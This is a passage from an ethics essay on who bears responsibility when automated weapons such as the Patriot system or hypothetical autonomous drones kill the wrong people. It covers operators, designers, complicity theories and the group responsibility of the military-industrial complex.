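Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In White's case, the rewritten NBC report says, without giving details, that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing the launchers to launch status, but a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Those findings took more than twenty months to be released. According to Riggs, the events were nearly impossible to reconstruct exactly because none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

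The published summaries of the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board's review propose no penalty for any commander or for Raytheon. Raytheon briefed the board on the Patriot's performance, and its spokesman referred Riggs's questions to the Army. This falls short of accountability as Verdiesen defines it, because the board could question Raytheon but could only advise the Pentagon, and the board's full report is classified. A woman later sued Raytheon over a friendly-fire death in Iraq, according to a Reuters headline in the AI Incident Database.

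The American and British governments also described the Tornado's loss differently. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the RAF's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The American announcement included the only cause on the list that lay inside the British aircraft and omitted the classification criteria.

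### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

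The Patriot cases do not fit this idea neatly, because the Army punished none of the operators. Any blame the crews took came from how the event was described. In its account of White's death, Central Command reported that operators mistook his aircraft for a missile, although the system had displayed it to them as one, and the released summary did not explain why. The Tornado's own crew is a clearer example. Riggs's battery was first told that the two dead airmen were at fault, and news reports later claimed that they had failed to switch on their IFF. The Board of Inquiry rejected this claim. The ground crew had checked the system before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had not turned it off.

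Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied the Patriot alongside other air-defence systems from around the world. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation have left many operators with only a minimal role in specific decisions to fire. To exercise meaningful control, an operator would need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's judgement rather than defer to it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had trouble with all three. Bode and Watts also worry that armed forces, by using such systems routinely, have made this reduced role seem normal without any public decision that it is acceptable.

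Devitt (2022) fears that militaries will put good soldiers in impossible conditions for making decisions, and she calls such soldiers "cooked apples". Her conditions for blame are close to the traditional ones of control and knowledge. The Patriot crews could intervene, as the battery that held its fire showed, but their knowledge was poor, and their training discouraged them from using the little time they had to learn more.

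The conditions behind the Patriot shootdowns still exist. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports many contributing problems, some of them systemic, as in 2003.

### Measuring the operator's share

To say that an operator barely controls a system, one needs some way of telling how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure of causal responsibility, the human's share in determining what a system does. In their main example, an automated module classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to engage it. If Y is the module's classification and Z is what the whole system finally does, the operator's share is:

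Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after one knows the classification. In the general formula, Y covers everything the automation measures, infers and selects.

Suppose the module examines 100 objects and labels 20 of them as missiles. The operator fires at 18 of the 20 and at nothing else.

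1. The operator fires in 18 per cent of all cases, so H(Z) = −0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82, or about 0.680 bits.
2. For the 80 objects without the missile label, the outcome is certain. For the other 20, the chance of firing is 90 per cent, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The average is H(Z | Y) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.469, or about 0.094 bits.
3. The operator's share is 0.094 / 0.680, or about 14 per cent.

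An operator who fired at all 20 would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the label could predict the outcome. An operator who refused to fire at half of them would have a share of 43 per cent.

Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do, assuming that the operator and the designers have the same priorities. If the module is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from lookalikes, the operator's share of the responsibility falls below 20 per cent, even though the operator always makes the final decision. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only veto it, because the information is the same in both cases. However, the model leaves out time, which was Sharkey's reason for ranking a veto below approval.

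The measure captures an operator's influence but not their understanding. An operator who tossed a coin over each of the 20 alleged missiles would also have a share of about 43 per cent, without responding to any reason. An operator who approved everything out of laziness would have a share of zero, but that would not excuse them. Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from the duties that come with a role, and the lazy operator has failed in those duties. The measure also doesn't determine how to divide the remaining share among engineers, buyers and commanders.

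This version also cannot assess a particular shootdown, because it averages over many cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore added three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a computer's classification. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the others, and all of them worked with both an accurate and a less accurate computer. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

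| Student's own ability | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

People's sense of responsibility followed their actual influence fairly well, falling when they contributed less. The large error, in the second row, is that students with low ability overrated themselves and kept intervening when they should have left almost everything to the accurate computer. This extra involvement raised their share of responsibility, and they made worse decisions than if they had simply obeyed the light.

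A second experiment, with 30 students of low ability, is closer to the Patriot's problem. Two computers were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones, but one was set to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms. It showed red 80 per cent of the time, and only about half of those warnings were right. The model predicts that people should rely on this computer much less, with a human share of 73 per cent instead of 12. The students did rely on it less, and their measured share was 85 per cent with this computer and 43 per cent with the other.

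The Patriot's broad criteria also reflected a strong wish not to miss a missile. If the experiment is any guide, crews left to themselves might have learned to discount the warnings, but they had been trained to trust the system. The comparison is loose, because the students got feedback after every decision and risked only points. Still, it suggests that the Defense Science Board's main remedy, more operator involvement and control, will help only if operators have information of their own to contribute. The Board also asked for better displays and a shared air picture.

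### How people divide blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two other experiments, on how observers assign blame. They used 780 participants and a medical case in which an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The last three correspond roughly to operator, designer and buyer.

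In the first experiment, with 260 people, responsibility ratings differed little between cases where the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions and cases where the nurse could only intervene. Removing the nurse from the process changed the ratings of the nurse, the designers and the board, with by far the largest change for the nurse. The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it failed them, participants held the designers and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse less responsible. The effect was statistically clear but small, accounting for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the designers and 3 per cent for the board.

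Even if a crew shows that the engineers built a bad system, people may blame the engineers and still blame the crew. Similarly, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

Meier, Wylie and Laham found something different in *Who's to Blame?*, which reports three studies with 628 people and includes military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, and in the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The two results may be compatible, since Meier and colleagues compared a human with a machine, while the hospital study compared people in different roles. Observers might excuse an operator when the machine seems to have done wrong, but not when someone points to the engineers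 behind it.

However, many people are unwilling to treat a weapon as a wrongdoer. *AI in the Sky* described a missile strike that risked a child's life, and only 51 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about an autonomous drone. The rest can blame only humans, and the operator is usually the easiest to identify.

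## Kalashnikov and the engineer's share of responsibility

Few people could name anyone who designed the Patriot, but the AK-47 is named after Mikhail Kalashnikov, who invented it for the Soviet army in 1946. Journalists later kept asking him about the people killed with it. His standard defence, quoted in the Taipei Times (2003), was "I made it to protect the motherland." Four years later he said that he slept well and that politicians were to blame for resorting to violence, according to MPR News' *AK-47 designer Mikhail Kalashnikov dead at 94* (2013). But shortly before his death he reportedly wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church about his "unbearable" spiritual pain and asked whether he was to blame for the deaths. According to The Daily Beast, the Church replied that it supports people who create weapons to protect the fatherland.

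Kalashnikov did not decide who got the rifle. The Soviet Union licensed China, Czechoslovakia, North Korea and other communist countries to make it, and he received no royalties, according to *Russia retires the Kalashnikov, but the killing won't stop*. That article cites an estimate by the writer Larry Kahaner that the rifle kills about 250,000 people a year. The rifle has only eight moving parts, so that unskilled workers could mass-produce it in wartime. This simplicity also made it easy to copy, and village workshops in Pakistan have made crude versions.

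### What Forge thinks a designer answers for

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the Australian philosopher John Forge (2007) uses the rifle to ask what any weapons designer is responsible for. His answer depends on the artefact's purpose, and he distinguishes three kinds. He discussed these with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, who later wrote the foreword to Umbrello's book, in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021).

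| Purpose | Meaning | Assault rifle | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | What the designer designs it to do | Killing or injuring people | Selecting and attacking targets |
| Derivative | A use that works only because of the primary purpose | Stopping an incident by threatening to shoot | Keeping insurgents in hiding because they fear an attack |
| Secondary | A fortuitous use that does not depend on the primary purpose | Holding a flower in the barrel | Propping open a hangar door |

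Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose of what they design. The designer of a lorry is not responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd, because lorries are for moving goods. This defence isn't open to the designer of a rifle, because rifles are designed to harm.

Forge judges weapons designers by two principles. The first is that it is wrong to harm people, except to prevent at least as much harm. The second is that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people, unless the provider has solid grounds for expecting those means to prevent at least as much harm as they cause. Designers could object that they harm nobody, since they only make drawings and calculations, but an engineer in a weapons laboratory can easily break the second principle even if they never break the first.

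A designer who provides a means to kill is not responsible for every killing done with it. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898 that German killing squads used more than forty years later to murder at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge thinks nobody could hold Mauser responsible for those murders. He says designers are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to believe the weapon would be used in the conflict where those killings took place. By this standard, an engineer who updates a drone for an army already at war is responsible for more killings than one who designs it in peacetime.

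Forge does not apply this standard consistently. He later says that Kalashnikov, who began his research in 1941, could not have known that his rifle would help to suppress dissent in East Germany in 1953, but was still responsible, along with others. The most charitable reading is that Kalashnikov is responsible for creating the means, not for each shot. Forge also says that blame has degrees but responsibility does not, so calling Kalashnikov responsible doesn't settle how much blame he deserves.

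### Why a design is worse than a delivery

Forge thinks Soviet factories were fully justified in supplying T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany. But the Soviet army later used tanks of the same design against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Individual tanks eventually wear out, but anyone with the materials and skills can reuse their design anywhere, at any time. Enthusiasts still build onagers, for example, using a catapult design that is more than 2,200 years old.

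Designers can also lose control of how their weapons are used within a few years. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme, and Szilard and other scientists proposed demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited island. The American government ignored them and bombed two Japanese cities.

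Forge does not think engineers can avoid the problem by working only on defensive or accurate weapons. A missile shield can protect a country from attack, but it can also protect an aggressor from retaliation. A precise bomb helps a pilot destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, but it helps equally if the hospital is the target.

Forge's position has hardened over time. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allowed weapons research if there was strong assurance that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he advised scientists to do it only under an immediate threat of aggression, and to keep the patents so that they could withdraw the licence afterwards. By 2021 he held that no moral person should do it. Forge says his argument does not assume pacifism, so he can accept that some wars are just and still object to designing weapons for them.

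Forge's principle does not by itself support this conclusion. The principle concerns the balance between harm caused and harm prevented, but he concludes that weapons research is wrong because nobody can design a weapon that has *only* good uses. A tank design might save millions of people in one war and still help to crush an uprising in the next decade. Forge could reply that a designer cannot estimate the balance because a design can be used indefinitely. That is a better argument, but refusing to design a weapon also has unforeseeable consequences. To rule out the research, Forge also needs the claim that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, which he makes explicitly in the debate.

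### Galliott's duty to take part

Galliott agrees that designers are responsible and is stricter than Forge in one way. He holds that designers keep some responsibility even if a weapon goes out of control, because they knew when they designed it that this could happen.

Galliott infers a duty to take part from this shared starting point. People with more power and resources have a greater obligation to act on a problem, especially if their resources helped to cause it. Weapons firms are in the best position to foresee harm, and fixing a weapon later, or after a less reputable firm has built it, costs more. A good firm could program a weapon to abort an attack when it detects a Red Cross symbol, or give it the locations of schools and hospitals to avoid. Galliott admits that these firms sometimes put profit before morality, so he wants governments to share the responsibility.

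Responsibility for a weapon does not by itself create a duty to build weapons, since Kalashnikov could have acted on his responsibility by campaigning against arms sales. Galliott's argument also depends on someone building the weapon anyway and on a conscientious engineer making it safer. An engineer cannot make it safer if the employer refuses to pay for the safeguards. Forge's argument about copying raises a further problem, because whoever copies the weapon can leave the safeguards out. A program that recognises hospitals could even help someone who wants to attack them.

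In the debate, Forge answers that he would welcome a world without such weapons, and that a designer is not accountable for the results of declining to design one. Galliott finds this too demanding. He says that cars kill people too, and we regulate them without forbidding anyone to design them. He also objects that Forge ignores degrees of responsibility, although modern weapons are collective work. Finally, he argues that society needs "people to be tools of the state", and that it may sometimes be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has approved. If the public does not support the weapon, he holds the politicians responsible.

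Forge's rejoinder answers the car example well, since cars are not made to kill. His claim that only blame has degrees partly answers the point about collective work, but he does not say how to divide blame among hundreds of engineers. He keeps his original view that a moral person does not do weapons research. Galliott's remark about tools of the state weakens his own position more than Forge's, because nobody holds a tool responsible. The remark also closely resembles Kalashnikov's claim that the politicians were to blame.

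### Does autonomy bring the engineer closer?

The designer of a rifle, such as Kalashnikov, has no influence on which targets its users choose, whereas the designers of an autonomous weapon help to determine which targets it attacks. Suppose an engineer must set how probable it has to be that a vehicle is a tank before a drone attacks it. In tests with 100 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles, the drone attacks 80 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles on the strict setting, and 95 tanks and 30 civilian vehicles on the loose setting. Whoever selects the loose setting accepts 25 more attacks on civilian vehicles in order to attack 15 more tanks.

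If the drone learned to recognise tanks from examples, the engineer cannot predict which tractor it will mistake for one. This loss of control is why Sparrow excused programmers who were not negligent. But the engineer still knows the error rate, or should have measured it, and can answer for that risk as Himmelreich's commanders do. Autonomy therefore gives engineers a greater part in choosing the *kinds* of target, although learning reduces their control over which particular objects the weapon attacks. They have the least control over errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

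Forge says that his account adds nothing about who is responsible when such a weapon selects civilians as targets, because he thinks the wrong was done when someone designed it. Goetze (2022) says more about this case in *Mind the Gap*, starting with an experience of Paul Scharre, who led an American sniper team in Afghanistan. The team saw a small girl scouting for the Taliban. Nobody suggested shooting her, although Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it. Goetze imagines armed drones that do shoot her, or that mistake a village for an insurgent compound and kill a girl talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie.

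Goetze accepts that none of the contributors is clearly to blame, because there were so many of them and they could predict so little. They are still "morally entangled" with what the drones did, meaning it is unclear where their own agency ends and the machine's behaviour begins. Engineers choose the training data and the system's goal, and they judge when the training is finished. Entanglement gives them reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise and help clean up, and would think badly of them if they only scolded the child. Engineers could take responsibility by explaining what happened, apologising, offering compensation and correcting the system. They could also give up military contracts and oppose such weapons.

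This fits the feeling that an engineer should not respond to a death like a stranger who reads about it in the news. But Goetze makes the strength of the obligation depend on how important the connection is to the engineer's identity. An engineer who regards the work as just a job would then owe the girl's family less than a devoted colleague who wrote the same code. Their actions seem a better basis for the obligation. Goetze's view also adds little if the engineers skipped a test, because then they are simply to blame.

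### Four defences

Most engineers who work on a weapon do not choose its targets or control its use, so any wrong they share in is mainly someone else's. Philosophers call sharing in another's wrong "complicity", and two theories of it differ on what makes someone an accomplice.

Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, bases accountability on intention. His principle holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that a group commits is accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference I make". His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. A single airman made almost no difference to the firestorm, but he was part of the group that caused it. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, this connection calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny, which nobody would demand of someone who was at home in Iowa.

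Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require a contribution instead, one that did or at least could help to cause the wrong. The accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, because Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing is enough. How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors, which Lepora and Goodin combine in a formula:

1. how bad the main wrong is
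2. how far the accomplice is responsible for the contribution
3. how much it contributes
4. how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose

Kalashnikov's defence was that the state decides, and it is true that he did not send tanks or soldiers anywhere. But complicity always involves a wrong that someone else commits, so blaming the politicians does not rule it out. His complicity depends on what he knew. In 1946 he could not have foreseen most later uses of the rifle, but he stayed in the arms business all his life, improving the design and promoting it at arms fairs. His early ignorance does not excuse this later work, because by then he knew how people used the rifle.

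The defence that "someone else would build it" fails completely under Kutz's principle, because the difference one makes is irrelevant to it. Lepora and Goodin give the defence some weight through their concept of centrality, which is the proportion of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. If there is a 30 per cent chance of an unlawful attack by a drone that needs a certain engineer's software, and a 10 per cent chance that it happens with a rival's drone instead, the engineer's centrality is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would be 25 per cent. A ready replacement therefore reduces the engineer's centrality, but removes it only if the engineer's work is never essential.

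Galliott treats the engineer's replaceability as a reason to take the job. Lepora and Goodin also allow for this, because they think complicity, though wrong in itself, can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve some greater good. To rely on that argument, a replaceable engineer would still have to show that their weapon is safer than the one a replacement would have built.

**"I wrote only one module."** Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. By continuing to work with the company, the engineer takes part in what it does. Kutz's second example is Miriam, who leans towards pacifism but does Defense Department-funded work in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks her work makes sense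 only as part of the funder's project, and that she can't plausibly believe otherwise.

Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects to Kutz's test because some people are very good at deceiving themselves about their work. She asks instead whether a person's description of their work is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation. Someone cannot reject the rules of basketball and remain a basketball player. Similarly, a programmer who claims to work on "image recognition" is describing only part of the job if the employer measures success by how many tanks the program finds. Her test works better than Kutz's for people who deceive themselves, but neither theory applies to someone who published a general-purpose program years before a weapons firm happened to use it.

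In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) include many more people. They describe AI researchers in general as "implicated subjects", Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from an unjust system without controlling it. They cite an analysis of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that even programmes for "basic research" could favour proposals that trained students for defence work. In their account, being implicated carries no blame or guilt, but is meant to prompt researchers to refuse military money where they can and to organise with others. The idea may be useful for that, but unlike the four factors, it cannot distinguish the author of a paper on computer vision from the engineer who chose the drone's loose setting.

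A maker may argue that the buyer knew the risks, and Sparrow accepted that a warning can transfer responsibility to whoever uses the weapon anyway. The warning helps if it is specific. A commander who learns that a drone mistakes one tractor in thirty for a tank can keep it away from farmland, but a notice that "errors may occur" gives the commander nothing to act on. However, a warning also shows that the maker foresaw the harm, and Lepora and Goodin hold that knowledge is what turns a contributor into an accomplice. The buyer can also accept the risk only for its own side, not for the farmer on the tractor, who was never consulted.

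An engineer can also be more than complicit in a wrong. In a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) say that people who literally cooperate in a wrong are co-principals, each fully responsible for it. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, this includes consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. An engineer who adjusts a drone's target list for an army that is attacking civilians would be in the same position, and none of the four defences would help the engineer much.

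### What engineers themselves accept

Surveys suggest that most engineers reject Forge's view but share some of the public's unease about autonomous weapons. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI professionals at American companies in 2019, and the research institute RAND surveyed software engineers in 2020 and 2021. CSET later compared the results.

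| | CSET | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 164 | 1,178 |
| Response rate | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| What it asked | Willingness to work on Pentagon projects | Comfort with military uses of AI |
| Main result | 38% positive, 40% neutral | Most comfortable with a wide variety of uses |
| Main objection | 59% named causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse | 71% uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

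Nearly 90 per cent of RAND's respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). Most of them therefore object less to weapons than to the absence of a human, and Umbrello thinks good planning and design can make that absence acceptable. At three large software companies, though, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI in general.

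About 99 in 100 people did not answer, so these percentages could be far from the views of the whole profession. Both surveys also predate the wars in which AI targeting became routine. The second most common concern in CSET's survey was a lack of say over matters such as a project's objectives and the publication of results. This is a serious problem for Galliott's argument, because engineers without such influence cannot build in the limits he wants.

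People may also set aside their stated ethical views when they need a job. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. The survey also compared respondents' concerns with where they had applied. For example, it asked those who strongly objected to military use of their work why they had applied to Amazon or Alphabet, which have military contracts. Common explanations were that they needed the money or could not avoid unethical employers. One respondent said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

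The sample is small and not representative, but the explanations are believable. A graduate with debts has less freedom to refuse than a senior engineer with other offers, and deserves less blame for the same work. Forge therefore cannot expect many individual engineers to refuse, and the limits Galliott hopes for will depend largely on what employers allow.

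## Can the military-industrial complex itself be responsible?

Many engineers cannot easily refuse weapons work, and few have much say over what their employers do with it, so blaming them individually will often be unfair. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), the philosopher Isaac Taylor proposes holding organisations responsible as well. Taylor accepts that individuals are sometimes responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but thinks that in some cases none are. Responsibility may then fall on group agents, which are organisations with their own goals, beliefs and decision procedures, such as an army or a missile manufacturer. It may also fall on the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces, government buyers and defence contractors that jointly produces weapons.

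Sparrow opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. If groups can be held responsible, this objection is much weaker, and Taylor concludes that using such weapons may be permissible in more cases. The proposal therefore matters beyond war crimes trials, because it could help to justify buying the weapons.

### A bus at dawn

An invented case shows why someone might want to blame a group. An autonomous drone patrols a road at dawn, looking for military lorries to destroy. It mistakes a bus for a lorry and kills fourteen passengers. Five people had a part in this:

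- The **engineer** tested the drone's recognition software on 2,000 images of civilian vehicles. It mistook 20 of them for military lorries, and 16 of those errors came from the 100 images taken in low sun. The engineer reported this to the product manager.
- The **product manager** at the same firm sent the defence ministry the average error rate, 1 per cent, because the contract asked for one average.
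- The **procurement officer** at the ministry approved the drone, because the contract allowed errors of up to 1 per cent.
- The **planner** chose dawn because civilian traffic is usually lightest then.
- The **commander** read that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred, and approved the mission.

The drone's error rate was 16 per cent in low sun and about 0.2 per cent (4 in 1,900) in all other conditions, so it was about 76 times as likely to make this mistake at dawn as at midday. The two people at the firm knew about the low-sun errors but not the mission, while the planner and the commander knew about the mission but not the errors. Any of the five could have asked another question, but it seems harsh to blame somebody who filled in a form correctly for fourteen deaths.

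### What makes a group an agent

Taylor draws on the theory of group agency by Christian List and Philip Pettit. They hold that a group is an agent if it has goals, forms beliefs about its surroundings, and acts on those beliefs to pursue the goals. Such a group is responsible for a choice if it meets three further conditions:

1. The choice is morally significant, so that the group could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
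2. The group has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
3. The group has the control it needs to choose between them.

Pettit uses a puzzle he calls the discursive dilemma to answer sceptics who say that a group's "belief" is only shorthand for what its members believe. Suppose a three-person committee must approve a drone if and only if a majority thinks it is accurate, a majority thinks it is safe from hackers, and a majority thinks the army needs it.

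| Member | Accurate? | Safe from hackers? | Needed? | Member's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Each question gets two votes out of three, so the committee's procedure leads it to approve a drone that every member would reject. Pettit concludes that none of the members can be held responsible for the approval.

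That conclusion is premature if the members can see the result, because any of them could refuse to sign and ask for another vote. It is more plausible if different offices answer the questions over several years and nobody compares the answers. Even then, someone designed the procedure, and someone could have noticed that it might produce approvals nobody wants.

### The army, the contractor and the complex

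An army meets List and Pettit's conditions fairly easily. It gets its goals from a government, collects intelligence, employs lawyers to judge its options and has a chain of command to carry out its decisions. It can also fail as a group in ways that resemble a person's negligence. Before the strike on the school at Minab, the American military already had the evidence it needed, like a person who writes an appointment in a diary and never opens it. We do not usually excuse people who miss appointments that way.

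Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with and hold to their word, and that such agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions. If he is right, contractors can be held responsible too. The firm that made the drone had a morally significant choice about what to tell the ministry, because it had the engineer's results and the contract did not prevent it from adding a page about low sun.

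However, a contractor does not fully control its own conduct. Its customer writes the requirements, its shareholders expect a profit, and secrecy laws limit what it may tell outsiders. These constraints may reduce its blame for a particular decision, as they would for a person, but it still has considerable control over its own test reports.

Unlike a company, state or army, the military-industrial complex has no leadership that decides for it. Its members compete for contracts and argue about prices, and nobody can say what the complex as a whole believes about a drone's accuracy. It can still be causally responsible for outcomes, just as polluters can together cause pollution without coordinating, but moral responsibility requires more than causation.

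In the bus case, the firm knew about the low sun and the army knew about the dawn mission, so between them they had everything needed to prevent the deaths. But no official, meeting or database brought the two facts together. Although the complex "knew" in a loose sense that the drone was dangerous at dawn, it never formed a belief on which it could act. It therefore fails the conditions for blame, even though the failure to connect the two facts is also what makes blaming it tempting.

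### Bringing up an institution

Taylor borrows a fallback from List and Pettit for groups that are not yet agents. Parents hold young children responsible for things the children do not fully understand, because this teaches them to take responsibility. We might treat the complex the same way. Taylor adds that this is justified only if it will push the complex towards becoming an agent, ideally by changing how it is organised. After the bus attack, for example, a government could publicly blame the complex until firms and armed forces set up a joint office that compares test results with mission plans.

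The fallback gives a reason to reform the complex, but it does not establish who is responsible for what happened to the fourteen passengers. Parents who scold a two-year-old for breaking a vase do not think the child was really at fault. If the complex was no more an agent than the two-year-old, scolding it may prevent the next attack but leave a responsibility gap for this one. Taylor's claim that his proposal may close the responsibility gap "or at least reduce its costs" is consistent with that result.

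The comparison has other weaknesses. A child hears the scolding and usually wants to please the parents, but nobody hears it on behalf of the complex as a whole. Its members may respond to blame by hiring better lawyers and spokespeople. A group that develops only to avoid punishment may also learn to avoid detection. Taylor could answer that children often obey at first from fear of punishment and later come to care about other people. Firms sometimes change in the same way, but usually because regulators keep checking on them.

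It is also doubtful whether the military-industrial complex should become a single agent with its own goals. A parliament would find such an agent harder to control than an army and suppliers that remain separate, check each other's claims and argue about money. The alternative could be a small joint safety office whose only goal is to connect the test results with the mission plans.

### Many hands

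According to Oimann's survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands when writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Better investigation solves only part of the problem. In the bus case, we know exactly what everyone did, but it is still hard to decide who should answer for the deaths.

Philosophers disagree about how the problem of many hands relates to the responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap said to arise from new AI systems can be reduced to many hands and collective agency. Oimann distinguishes the two because in a typical case of many hands one can still hold the group responsible, even if blaming its members seems unfair, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to hold responsible. Her distinction works for a company or an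 army but not for the military-industrial complex, because if the complex is not an agent, a case of many hands can also leave nobody to hold responsible.

Critics of shared responsibility worry that it shrinks to almost nothing when hundreds of people share it. Oimann replies that there is no fixed amount to divide, so adding contributors need not reduce anyone's responsibility. Two burglars who carry a piano out of a house together are each guilty of stealing the whole piano. But the burglars had the same plan, while the engineer, the planner and the rest had no plan to attack a bus, and each made a small mistake at most. For cases like theirs, Oimann reports a different answer from Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who argue that it is fitting to hold many people responsible, each to a fairly small degree.

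Individual responsibility may still not account for all the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the crash of an airliner on Mount Erebus. Individuals were responsible in both cases, but on leading theories their joint responsibility does not cover all the harm, and people still want someone to apologise or face a penalty for the rest. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* raises the same problem using a report on "systemic" wrongdoing, in which many individuals each played a small part but the result was no less appalling.

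Group agents are supposed to bear this remainder. Another answer is that there is no remainder, because small faults can have terrible results. A driver who glances at the radio for a second and kills a cyclist has been only slightly careless, though the result is terrible. The bus case gives some support to both answers. No undiscovered wrongdoer accounts for the gap between the five people's mistakes and the massacre, but requiring test reports to contain a single average was a serious mistake, and an organisation was more responsible for it than any of the five were.

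### Blaming and punishing a group

A group has no feelings, so it seems unable to feel guilt. Defenders of group responsibility usually reply that what matters is how an agent functions. A firm that admits a fault, compensates the victims, recalls the drone and changes its testing has done what guilt is supposed to make people do. Its managers may also feel guilty on its behalf. This is a good reply if blame is meant to produce repair and reform. It is less convincing if the relatives of the dead want remorse, because they may reasonably doubt that a firm's public statement expresses any.

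Punishment is harder to limit to people who did something wrong. If the contractor is fined, a cleaner may lose their job, and a fine for the army comes out of taxes, some of which the victims' own relatives may pay. In 2023 the philosopher Niël Conradie answered this objection by distinguishing blame, sanctions and burdens. Blame is anger or disapproval directed at the group. Sanctions are penalties, such as a fine or a duty to reform. Burdens are the harmful effects that blame and sanctions have on anyone, including people who did nothing wrong.

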